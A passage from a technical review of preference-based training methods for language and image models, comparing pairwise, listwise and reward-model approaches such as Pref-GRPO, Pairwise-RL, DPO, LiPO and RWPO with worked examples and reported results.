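| The same scores, converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from direct comparison (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The conversion accounts for 12 per cent of Pref-GRPO's gain over score-based training on UniGenBench (0.70 of 5.84 points) and 26 per cent on GenEval. The rest comes from replacing the scorer with a model that compares images directly, but this experiment cannot separate the effect of comparing images from the effect of using a better model.

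Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor. Their example images partly support this, since converting scores to win rates alone greatly reduced the drift towards darkness. They attribute the improvement partly to the wider spread of win rates, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes any difference in spread. A more likely reason is that win rates limit the reward for an outlier. In a group of eight, an image whose score is far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65. With win rates and no ties, the best image gets 1.53 however large its lead, so the model gains less from exploiting a quirk of the scorer.

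The conversion cannot correct a wrong order. In the travel example, it would assign advantages of 1.34 to B, 0.45 to A, −0.45 to D and −1.34 to C, so B would still rank above A and D above C.

Evidence from another task suggests that direct comparison itself is valuable. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested Pref-GRPO on ArenaRL's benchmarks with the same judge model and backbone as GRPO, and let the judge compare only final answers. Pref-GRPO won 32.2 per cent of comparisons on travel planning, compared with 16.4 per cent for GRPO, and 47.3 per cent on research reports, compared with 25.2 per cent. It also completed 96 per cent of the reports. Neither method's judge was given the reasoning or the tool calls, so the extra information given to ArenaRL's judge cannot explain the gap. Together with the image control, the result suggests that most of the benefit comes from giving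 the judge both answers at once, and a smaller part from the format of the reward.

When win rates within a group serve as rewards, their average is always one half, so it cannot show whether the policy is improving. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that GRPO with rewards that depend on the group trains each response to beat the others, as in a zero-sum game. This is harmful when the reward is meant to make the group diverse, but it suits a method that aims to produce answers that beat the current ones. Gao, Shi and colleagues also note that in a group of two, standardisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so ordinary GRPO already trains only on which answer scored higher.

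### A fixed opponent

Average rewards become meaningful again if all answers to a prompt are compared with the same answer. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance developed such a method, Pairwise-RL, in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*. Each training prompt has a reference answer, and the reward for a new answer is the probability that it beats the reference.

The reward model is a language model that answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether one answer is better than another. Such models often favour an answer because of its position, so Xu and colleagues put both orders of every pair in the same training batch and penalised the model for inconsistent judgements. During policy training, they average the model's predictions for the two orders. If the predicted chance that the new answer is better is 0.70 when it comes first and 0.56 when it comes second, the reward is 0.63.

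Trained on about 262,000 human comparisons, this model ranked 69.5 per cent of pairs correctly on internal test data, against 65.8 per cent for an ordinary scalar reward model. On prompts from outside the training distribution the figures were 74.4 and 70.9 per cent, and the two models were about equal on the public benchmark RewardBench. The pairwise reward raised PPO's overall score on internal tests from 50.9 to 52.3 with a 70-billion-parameter policy. It also improved results on six of eight public benchmarks and worsened them on the other two, one of which tests programming. These gains are much smaller than ArenaRL's, but the baseline was a working two-stage pipeline rather than one that had stalled.

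The choice of reference answer affected the overall score in tests on a smaller policy. The score was 39.2 when the reference was a single random sample from the starting model, 41.7 when it was the best of 30 samples, and 41.2 when it was the best of 50. An ordinary scalar reward model picked the best sample, and Xu and colleagues suggest that its top choices become unreliable when there are too many candidates. Using the worst of five samples gave 40.1, better than a random sample. They attribute this to random samples varying in quality from prompt to prompt, which makes the reward mean different things for different prompts.

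A fixed reference can also reintroduce the compression. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer beats the reference 73 per cent of the time if it scores 1 point higher, 95 per cent if it scores 3 points higher, and 98 per cent if it scores 4 points higher. The first point therefore raises the reward by 0.23 and the fourth by only 0.03. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it discourages the policy from over-optimising prompts on which it already does well. But once the policy scores well above its references, good answers and better ones receive nearly the same reward.

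### Passing a ranking down to steps

A rank shows which trajectory was better but not which of its steps made it better. ArenaFlow keeps ArenaRL's tournament and asks the judge for more after each comparison. The judge also lists the steps that did most to win it, such as finding a cheaper train that kept the trip within budget. If $A_i$ is the advantage of trajectory $i$ from its rank, step $k$ gets

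$$A_i^k = A_i + \max(A_i, 0)\, g_i^k$$

where $g_i^k$ runs from 0 for a step the judge never listed to 1 for the step with the most support. A listing in a later round counts for more, because the trajectory was then facing a stronger opponent. In a trajectory with an advantage of 1.2, the best-supported step gets 2.4 and an unlisted step keeps 1.2. In a trajectory with a negative advantage, all the steps share the same penalty, so the method does not locate mistakes.

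The judge also writes short descriptions of strategies that worked. ArenaFlow stores them, tracks which ones the judge credits with later wins, and puts the most useful ones in the prompt for similar tasks.

Without the fine-tuning stage on example trajectories, ArenaFlow won 55.4 per cent of the time on travel planning and ArenaRL 35.9. Removing the step advantages lowered ArenaFlow's win rate to 48.6 per cent. Removing the stored strategies, which reach the policy as text in its prompt rather than through the reward, lowered it to 41.2, a drop about twice as large. The step advantages still contributed 6.8 points, which is evidence that one number per trajectory had left out something useful. To check the judge's choice of steps, Zhang and colleagues had three people label 200 comparisons. Measured against those labels, the judge's F1 score, which accounts for both missed steps and false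 alarms, was 79.5 out of 100.

### What comparisons cost

Zhang and colleagues also report what each method's judge costs on travel planning, for eight groups of 16 trajectories:

| Method | Judge calls | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 128 | 0.29 |
| Pref-GRPO | 960 | 3.87 |
| ArenaRL | 240 | 1.52 |
| ArenaFlow | 248 | 1.97 |

The figures for Pref-GRPO and ArenaRL match one call per comparison, and ArenaFlow's figure is one call per group higher. A judge that needs a separate call for each order would roughly double all three. For images, the delay was modest because the comparisons can run in parallel. Wang and colleagues measured an increase from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with groups of 8, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16.

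The extra calls also complicate the comparison with GRPO. With 960 calls, as in Pref-GRPO, GRPO could score every trajectory seven or eight times and average the results, which would cut independent noise by a factor of about 2.7. The table doesn't include this baseline, which would show how much of the gain comes from comparing trajectories and how much from calling the judge more often. Averaging would not remove a consistent bias in the scores.

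Comparisons also contain errors. Even after training against order bias, ByteDance's reward model had an accuracy on unfamiliar prompts of 74.4 per cent with each pair in one order and 70.5 per cent with the order reversed. Random errors affect win rates less, because each win rate averages several verdicts. When Wang and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of Pref-GRPO's verdicts at random, its UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. A judge that always preferred the more colourful image would be a harder test, because its errors would all favour the same images.

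Ranks also treat small and large gaps alike. If four plans have qualities of 0.88, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.20, exact scores give advantages of 0.61, 0.58, 0.54 and −1.73, so training favours the three good plans and discourages the bad one. Ranks give the third plan −0.45, so training discourages it too, although it is almost as good as the first. If all four plans are equally good, a knockout still produces a winner and a full set of advantages, so every group of equal answers adds noise to training. A judge that could declare a tie would avoid this, as long as developers did not then divide by the spread.

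## Training the policy on pairs and ranked lists

ArenaRL and Pref-GRPO turn comparisons into rewards and train on those rewards with GRPO. Other methods use the comparisons directly in a loss on the policy's probabilities. DPO does this for pairs by fitting the policy's implicit reward to them, and several later methods extend this to ranked lists.

### What DPO does to each response

Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected response. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference policy stays fixed, so gradient descent on one pair moves the parameters along

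$$\beta\, \sigma(s_l - s_w)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l)\big)$$

The term in brackets raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's, with equal weight. The factor $\sigma(s_l - s_w)$ scales both changes, and it shrinks as the policy learns to score the preferred response above the rejected one.

Suppose an annotator prefers "The sky is blue because air scatters blue light" to "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea". The first five words are identical, so their contributions to the bracket cancel. From the sixth word on, training pushes up the probability of every word in the first answer and pushes down the probability of every word in the second, whichever word the annotator objected to.

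The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. If the preferred response loses half its probability and the rejected one loses seven-eighths, the gap between their log-ratios grows by $\log 4$, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared. If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each response, the update always makes the preferred response more likely. But in a neural network the responses share parameters, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of a similar one.

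DPO gives mislabelled pairs a lot of weight. If the policy scores one response 3 points above another and an annotator picks the lower-scoring one by mistake, the pair gets a weight of 0.95. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the logistic loss with a symmetric one, for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is constant. The symmetric loss $\ell(z) = \sigma(-z)$, for example, gives the same pair a weight of 0.045. They prove that if labels flip at fixed rates below one half and data is unlimited, a symmetric loss ranks any two reward functions in the same order on noisy labels as on clean ones.

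### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each choice has the softmax probability of the chosen response's score among the responses still available. For responses numbered from best to worst,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

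If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.486 under Plackett–Luce, which is the probability of picking A first (0.665) times the probability of then picking B over C (0.731). Multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the three pairs instead gives 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881, or 0.471. Three separate comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, with a combined probability of 13 per cent in this example. A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, so Plackett–Luce divides all the probability among the six possible orders.

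The two losses train the policy in similar ways. The table gives the push on each response's score, first when all the scores are zero and then when they have reached 2, 1 and 0.

| Response | Plackett–Luce, scores all 0 | Three pairs, scores all 0 | Plackett–Luce, scores 2, 1, 0 | Three pairs, scores 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.67 | +1.00 | +0.33 | +0.39 |
| B | +0.17 | 0 | +0.02 | 0 |
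| C | −0.83 | −1.00 | −0.36 | −0.39 |

Plackett–Luce pushes C hardest because C loses at both stages. With pairs, B's win over C exactly offsets its loss to A.

Counting pairs also exaggerates how much information a ranking contains. Each of InstructGPT's rankings of nine responses yields 36 pairs, which could carry 36 bits if they were independent. But nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits.

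Like Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce assumes one score per response, and the two models are identical when there are only two responses. The chance that A ranks above B depends only on their two scores. A Plackett–Luce model fitted to the rankings of the three groups in Condorcet's paradox would therefore give all three answers the same score, even if every annotator supplied a full ranking.

### LiPO and the weighting of pairs

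Rafailov and colleagues wrote down a Plackett–Luce version of DPO but did not test it. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, tested it alongside other losses from learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to order documents. All the losses act on the policy's implicit rewards. The paper's main criticism of DPO and Plackett–Luce is that both use only the order of the responses. Both therefore treat a list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

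Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, takes DPO's loss on every pair in the list and multiplies it by

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

where $\psi_i$ is the response's quality label and $\tau_i$ its position when the policy's current scores order the list. The first factor grows with the gap in quality. The second is largest for pairs that involve the top of the list, so mistakes there count for more. Suppose the labels are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the policy already has the order right. The pair of best and worst then gets 2.4 times the weight of the top two and nearly nine times the weight of the bottom two. In the two lists that Liu and colleagues contrast, the pair of best and worst gets 50 times more weight in the first list than in the second.

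The main experiments used eight responses per prompt, sampled from a fine-tuned T5 model. An 11-billion-parameter reward model, fitted to human preferences, compared every pair of responses, and each response's label was its average chance of winning these comparisons. The table shows how often PaLM 2, acting as judge, preferred the trained policy's response to the dataset's target text.

| Policy size and task | DPO on all pairs | Plackett–Luce | LiPO-λ |
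|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million, Reddit summaries | 67.1% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| 770 million, helpful dialogue | 44.8% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| 11 billion, Reddit summaries | 82.4% | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| 11 billion, helpful dialogue | 68.8% | 68.8% | 69.8% |

Plackett–Luce did no better than DPO on pairs from the same lists, so modelling the whole ranking brought no measurable benefit. LiPO-λ's lead was consistent but mostly small. Human raters saw a larger difference on summaries, preferring LiPO-λ's 40 per cent of the time, DPO's 19 per cent and Plackett–Luce's 16 per cent. On dialogue, the shares were 27, 20 and 20 per cent.

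LiPO-λ did better than DPO partly because it used more of the information in the quality labels, each of which is a single score from a model fitted to human comparisons. In these experiments, LiPO-λ was therefore a two-stage pipeline with an unusual second stage. The scores were not enough without comparisons between responses. Fitting each implicit reward to its label separately, with a squared error, cut the 770-million-parameter model's results to 39.9 per cent on summaries and 22.0 per cent on dialogue.

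Liu and colleagues also trained on human rankings of three responses from the OpenAssistant dataset, without the reward model. LiPO-λ won 27.1 per cent of comparisons, DPO 25.5 and Plackett–Luce 23.5. The validation set had 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ led DPO by only two or three prompts.

### Ranked lists that train a reward model

A method can use ranked lists and still train a reward model. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collect rankings of robot behaviour, fit an ordinary scalar reward to them, and train a policy on that reward. In their method, LiRE, annotators make the usual comparison between two segments, judging the first better, worse or equally good.

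LiRE builds a ranking from these answers by choosing which segments to compare. It compares a new segment with one in the middle of the existing list, then with one in the middle of the half the answer indicates, and repeats this until it finds the right place. Segments that an annotator calls equal share a place. Ranking 100 segments this way takes at most 573 comparisons and yields 4,950 pairs. Comparing 573 independently chosen pairs would yield only those pairs but would cover 1,146 segments, so LiRE produces more pairs from a less varied set of segments. Choi and colleagues limit this loss of variety by building several shorter lists.

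They argue that a list shows how strongly people prefer one segment to another. If C ranks above B and B above A, the gap between C and A must be larger than the gap between C and B. But the ranking doesn't show where B lies between A and C. Segments with qualities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 produce the same list as segments with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. A list shows that a gap is large only when other segments fall inside it, which is more likely in a longer list, or when annotators call the closer pair equal.

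The reward model trains on all the pairs from the list. Choi and colleagues also tried a Plackett–Luce loss on whole lists, but the pairwise loss gave better results in most cases. LiPO's experiments also suggest that the extra comparisons help more than the listwise loss does.

On simulated robot tasks, LiRE beat earlier offline methods in most cases. Choi and colleagues built new datasets for these tests because on some datasets in D4RL, the benchmark most earlier work had used, standard offline algorithms learn good policies even from a reward that is zero, random or reversed. This happens because the algorithms tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Kang and colleagues' Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah data came from D4RL, which is another reason not to read their scores as a measure of what a reward model loses.

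### Mixing criteria into one target

*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses data that rates each response on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and fluency. Each criterion gives a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt, with higher probabilities for better responses. The paper's method, λ-DPO, averages the four distributions with weights $\lambda$ and trains the policy so that a softmax of its implicit rewards over the same responses matches the average.

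Suppose honesty gives A, B and C shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and helpfulness gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If the two criteria count equally, the target is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A policy that starts from equal shares is then trained to raise A and C and lower B, although B was second on both criteria. The target still has only one number per response, so it doesn't show which criterion A did well on.

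Sun and colleagues write that changing $\lambda$ after training steers the model without retraining. In their formulas, however, the policy takes only the prompt as input, not $\lambda$. Their loss is also linear in $\lambda$, so drawing the weights at random during training gives the same expected gradient as fixing them at their average.

The experiments measured accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, rather than human preferences.

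| Model | SimPO | DPO | λ-DPO, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.7% | 43.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 36.8% | 36.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2% | 58.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.3% | 60.5% | 61.5% |

SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference policy. In an ablation on the 1-billion-parameter model, λ-DPO scored between 45.5 and 45.8 per cent with all the weight on one criterion. Single-criterion lists therefore account for between 72 and 82 per cent of the improvement over DPO, and mixing the criteria added at most 0.7 points. Unlike DPO, the single-criterion version uses more responses per prompt and has graded targets, and the ablation does not separate the effects of these two changes.

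A version that learned which weights to sample reached 46.8 per cent. Sun and colleagues fitted its weights to five average scores on the same six benchmarks, so this figure does not come from an independent test.

### A listwise loss without rankings

In the work of Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, "listwise" refers to the shape of the loss. The feedback consists of absolute rewards, usually from a program that checks answers, and nobody ranks anything. For a group of sampled responses, the method defines the policy's share of each response as

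$$P_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_k = \log \frac{\pi(y_k)}{\pi_b(y_k)}$$

where $\pi_b$ is the policy that produced the group. If the policy has not changed since then, every share is equal. The target share $w_k$ is proportional to $e^{R_k/\tau}$, where $R_k$ is the reward and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the target favours high rewards. The main version minimises the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, P)$, which pushes each response's log-probability by $w_k - P_k$.

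With one correct response, two wrong ones, and $\tau$ set to the standard deviation of their rewards, 0.47, the targets are 0.81, 0.10 and 0.10. The first pushes are therefore +0.47, −0.24 and −0.24, almost the same as GRPO's advantages divided by the group size. The methods differ when they make several updates on the same group. Listwise Policy Optimization's pushes shrink to zero as the shares approach the targets, while GRPO's advantages stay the same, so its clipping rule has to limit the change.

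Qu and colleagues prove that their second version, which minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, has exactly the same gradient as a group-based policy gradient on the first update. When they made only one update per group, its training curves were practically indistinguishable from GRPO's, so GRPO is already listwise in this sense.

With two responses and rewards of 1 and 0, the main version becomes a pairwise loss. Let $d$ be the score of the correct response minus the score of the wrong one, and let $p = 1/(1 + e^{-1/\tau})$ be the correct response's target share. The loss is then

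$$L = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-d)$$

This is DPO's logistic loss with a softened label. At $\tau = 0.5$, $p$ is 0.88 rather than 1, and the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is 2, whereas DPO's loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap widens. DPO also measures its scores against a fixed reference policy rather than the policy that just produced the responses.

Qu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on competition mathematics with groups of eight. They compared their method with each of three policy-gradient methods at that method's temperature, so that only the loss differed. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

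| Model and temperature | Policy gradient | Listwise, main version | Listwise, reversed divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 32.5% | 35.3% | 35.0% |
| 1.7B, Dr. GRPO | 32.2% | 33.4% | 32.9% |
| 1.7B, MaxRL | 32.4% | 35.0% | 33.6% |
| 8B, GRPO | 47.6% | 50.3% | 48.7% |
| 8B, Dr. GRPO | 49.1% | 49.5% | 47.7% |
| 8B, MaxRL | 48.6% | 50.5% | 50.6% |

The listwise loss did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. Both sides of each comparison used the same scalar rewards, so none of the gain can come from extra feedback.

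Another test kept the same targets but removed the competition between responses, raising each response's log-probability in proportion to its target share. In the example, this would push up all three responses, including the two wrong answers. Accuracy on mathematics fell far below GRPO's. The loss must therefore compare responses with each other as well as use the target values, much as Liu and colleagues found with their squared error.

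### Deriving ranking losses from inference

De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, derive DPO and GRPO from a common starting point, known as control as inference. This approach treats success as something already observed and works out which behaviour would make it likely. Here the observation is an ordering of a batch of $N$ trajectories. If $\Phi$ is the probability of that ordering given the batch, the new policy $q$ should maximise

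$$\mathbb{E}_q(\log \Phi) - N\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term favours trajectories that make the observed ordering likely, and the second keeps $q$ near the current policy $\pi$. Using Plackett–Luce for $\Phi$, with log-ratios as scores, gives a ranking loss. For $N = 2$, this loss reduces to DPO's logistic loss, up to a rescaling of the temperature. If $\Phi$ instead models only which trajectory wins, replacing one logarithm of a sum with an average gives a reward minus the group's mean. This is GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation.

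The derivation assumes that all trajectories have one consistent order, and de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that cyclic preferences would need a different treatment. The derivation therefore gives another reason to use a Plackett–Luce loss but does not extend the kinds of preferences the loss can represent.

Their analysis also shows that rankings can obscure differences in average reward when rewards are noisy. If one option always gives a reward of 10 and another averages 0 with a standard deviation of 100, the worse option still wins 46 per cent of comparisons. In their tests, DPO drifted towards choosing evenly among the options as the noise grew, whereas GRPO kept finding the better option as long as they lowered its learning rate. But when rewards contained extreme outliers, GRPO became unstable and the methods based on order did not.

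The language-model experiments test a simpler rule, which samples $C$ past trajectories and imitates the best $K$. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with pass-or-fail rewards, imitating the best one or two of five performed about as well as GRPO and PPO. With the best three, success peaked at around 40 per cent and then collapsed, because the policy also imitated failures whenever a sample had fewer than three successes. On a question-answering task with a search tool, imitating the best of four reached 35.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 33.6 for GRPO and 32.5 for PPO in an earlier paper. None of these runs used a Plackett–Luce loss.

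### When ranks lose information

Scores can hold information that a ranking lacks. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks where a program can calculate the exact value of every solution. In the orienteering problem, for example, a traveller who can cover only a limited distance chooses which places to visit and collects a prize at each. Ordinary preference optimisation samples several routes, labels the better one in each pair and trains with a loss like DPO's. The better route gets the same label whether it collects 0.01 more than the other or 10 more.

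Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization (RWPO) puts the gap back by giving the better route's side of the loss a weight of

$$1 + \lambda\, \frac{r_i - r_j}{\bar{\Delta}}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gap in the batch and $\lambda$ is 0.5 or 1. The version in the main experiments also gives the opposite verdict a weight of 1, which stops the policy from separating near-ties too strongly. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a gap three times the average gives weights of 2.5 and 1. For that pair alone, the loss is lowest when the policy's preference probability is 2.5/3.5, or 71 per cent. For a gap one-tenth of the average, it is lowest at 51 per cent.

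The table gives the average total prize or value for RWPO, unweighted preferences, and POMO, a policy-gradient method that trains on the values themselves. The smallest size of each problem is closest to the training problems, and the policies had no further training for the larger sizes.

| Problem | POMO | Unweighted preferences | RWPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orienteering, 100 places | 33.15 | 33.26 | 33.29 |
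| Orienteering, 500 places | 65.1 | 35.7 | 74.9 |
| Orienteering, 1,000 places | 79.3 | 41.2 | 99.6 |
| Knapsack, 200 items | 57.62 | 57.63 | 57.63 |
| Knapsack, 500 items | 128.3 | 108.8 | 126.5 |
| Knapsack, 1,000 items | 254.5 | 147.5 | 253.5 |
| Knapsack, 2,000 items | 471.6 | 230.2 | 503.2 |

At the smallest sizes, leaving out the gaps barely hurt performance. On larger problems, the unweighted policy did far worse than both methods that used the values. POMO still beat RWPO on two of the knapsack sizes, so converting values into weighted comparisons was not always better than training on the values directly. The gain from weighting was also smaller elsewhere, and RWPO was marginally worse than unweighted preferences at 500 places on one of the four problem types, a routing task with uncertain prizes.

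These tasks favour RWPO because the gaps are exact. If the values came from the noisy judge in the travel-planning example, whose errors were as large as the differences between plans, weighting by the gap would often amplify those errors.

### What each objective keeps

The table compares what each loss retains of the judgements or rewards it starts from. It also includes Nash-MD, which trains against a preference model, for contrast.

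| Objective | Order | Size of gaps | Ties | Cycles | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Kept | Only through how often annotators disagree | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Plackett–Luce | Kept | Only through how often annotators disagree | Forced into an order | Dropped | Dropped |
| LiPO-λ | Kept | Kept as weights on pairs | Skipped | Dropped | Dropped |
| λ-DPO | Kept | Kept as target shares | Kept | Dropped | Reduced to an average over criteria |
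| Listwise Policy Optimization | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| LiRE | Kept | Partly, as distance in the list | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| RWPO | Kept | Kept as weights on pairs | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Nash-MD | Kept | Only through how often annotators disagree | Kept as even odds | Kept | Dropped |

Training without the gaps can still improve on the reference policy. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward puts all responses in the true order, the policy that maximises it, with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, has a higher expected true reward than the reference policy. They assume that the reference policy gives every response some probability and that the responses are not all equally good.

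The policy can still improve less than it would with the correct gaps between scores. For example, if the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 but the fitted scores are 2, 1.9 and 0, then with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy produces A 49 per cent of the time and B 44 per cent. Its average true score is 1.42, up from 1 for the reference policy, but the correct gaps would have raised it to 1.58.

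## Why the two-stage pipeline often does better anyway

In most published tests on language models, policies trained through a reward model have done better than policies trained directly on people's comparisons. By the bottleneck argument, direct training should have done at least as well. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two routes give the same policy under ideal conditions, and ran a series of experiments to find out why they differ in practice.

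### The same data by two routes

The task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the models came from Pythia, an open family of language models. Both routes started from the same checkpoint, already fine-tuned on example summaries, and used the same 93,000 or so human comparisons. The direct route was ordinary offline DPO. For the two-stage route, Swamy and colleagues fitted a reward model to the comparisons, starting from that checkpoint, and used it to make new training pairs:

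1. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post.
2. The reward model ranked them.
3. The top and bottom summaries became the preferred and rejected responses.
4. The policy trained on these pairs with the DPO loss.

This is a form of online DPO, although the policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before training. Many comparisons of RLHF with DPO use PPO for RLHF, so they change the optimisation method as well as the route. Here both routes used the same loss and settings, and only the pairs differed. The policy also never received a score, only the reward model's choice of best and worst summary, so the effect of reward variance that Razin and colleagues describe can't explain the outcome.

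The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one, across three training seeds.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | not tested |
| Online DPO from the starting checkpoint | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

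Online DPO led offline DPO by about six points at both sizes when the two started from the same checkpoint and took the same number of steps. With 600 test posts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about two points in a single run.

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the bottleneck argument. The offline DPO policy had already trained on all the human comparisons. Online DPO with a reward model fitted to those same comparisons then raised the smaller policy's win rate by another 9.6 points, while a second pass over the comparisons raised it by only 2.5. An earlier version of the paper also reports a check that did not use GPT-4o, which measured how well the policy fitted the human comparisons after a penalty for drift. Online DPO improved that measure too, so the gain was not limited to GPT-4o's judgments.

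### Five explanations

Fresh samples may be more useful than old ones because they show what the policy does now. Swamy and colleagues reply that, by the data-processing inequality, fresh samples add no new human judgements. Anyone with the reward model and unlimited computing power could work out the best policy without sampling. Their argument does not rule out that fresh samples could help a learner with limited computing power.

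Offline DPO may also fail to keep the policy near its reference. RLHF's drift penalty averages over the policy's own responses, whereas offline DPO adjusts only the responses in its dataset, so in theory it needs data covering everything the policy might produce. Swamy and colleagues accept that this explains some of the gap, but they cite earlier work in which adding an explicit drift penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it, and tasks where online methods did better even though staying near the reference policy mattered little. They also point out that both routes in their own experiment used the same regulariser. That point is weaker, because the regulariser acts through the training pairs, and only the online pairs came from the policy itself.

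Another proposed explanation is that online training is an easier optimisation problem. Redundant examples can make a solution easier to find, just as extra filled squares make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones determine the answer. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of posts in online training and used the reward model to label the additional summaries. The win rate rose only from 56.1 to 56.6 per cent for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 per cent for the larger. These small gains count against the explanation, unless the original set of posts was large enough to give the full benefit.

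The benefit of the extra online round did not depend on varied data, which reward models might use better than policies do. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs written only by the starting checkpoint and labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then won 56.8 per cent of the time, online DPO from the starting checkpoint 58.8 per cent, and online DPO from the offline policy 65.2 per cent, so the extra round still added 8.4 points.

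But the same test gives some support to the first explanation. When the offline pairs came from the starting checkpoint, online DPO's lead from that checkpoint shrank from 6.4 points to 2. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of samples. A smaller lead is also what one would expect if much of the original lead was due to the source of the samples. The two experiments are hard to compare directly because GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the final verdicts in the second.

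The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The earlier version of the paper tests three scorers trained from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons: an ordinary reward model, a policy that scores a response by its log-probability, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out comparisons, the ordinary reward model was the most accurate and DPO's implicit reward was the least accurate.

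The researchers then used each scorer for best-of-N selection, which samples N summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, win rates ranked the scorers in the same order as accuracy had, whether the samples came from the starting checkpoint or the DPO policy. Reward models generalised better, but they were already more accurate on familiar data. Their better generalisation still needs an explanation, since all three scorers were trained on the same data and used almost the same network.

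### Judging is easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues propose that the two-stage pipeline often does better because of a generation–verification gap, meaning that for many tasks a rule for judging an answer is simpler than a rule for producing one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to learn that a route should reach the exit without crossing a wall, which a few varied routes can show. A policy has to learn which way to go from every cell, so the comparisons would have to determine the right move from each one.

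This alone does not explain the experiment, because the reward model and the policy were almost identical networks and could express the same scores. The proposal also depends on the premise that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. If so, the first stage tends to find a simple reward, and the second stage finds the best policy for it. The pipeline then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches all the policies its network can represent.

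Swamy and colleagues prove an equivalence that holds for any restricted set of reward functions, provided the policy network can represent the best policy for each one. Fitting a reward from that set and then optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the comparisons directly while searching only among those best policies. They know of no practical way to limit the direct search to those policies other than fitting a reward first.

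DPO's implicit reward is harder to learn because a policy must assign a probability to every token before the rest of the response exists. With no reference policy and an entropy bonus of weight one, the best policy chooses the next token $a$ after a partial response $s$ according to

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} e^{r(y)}$$

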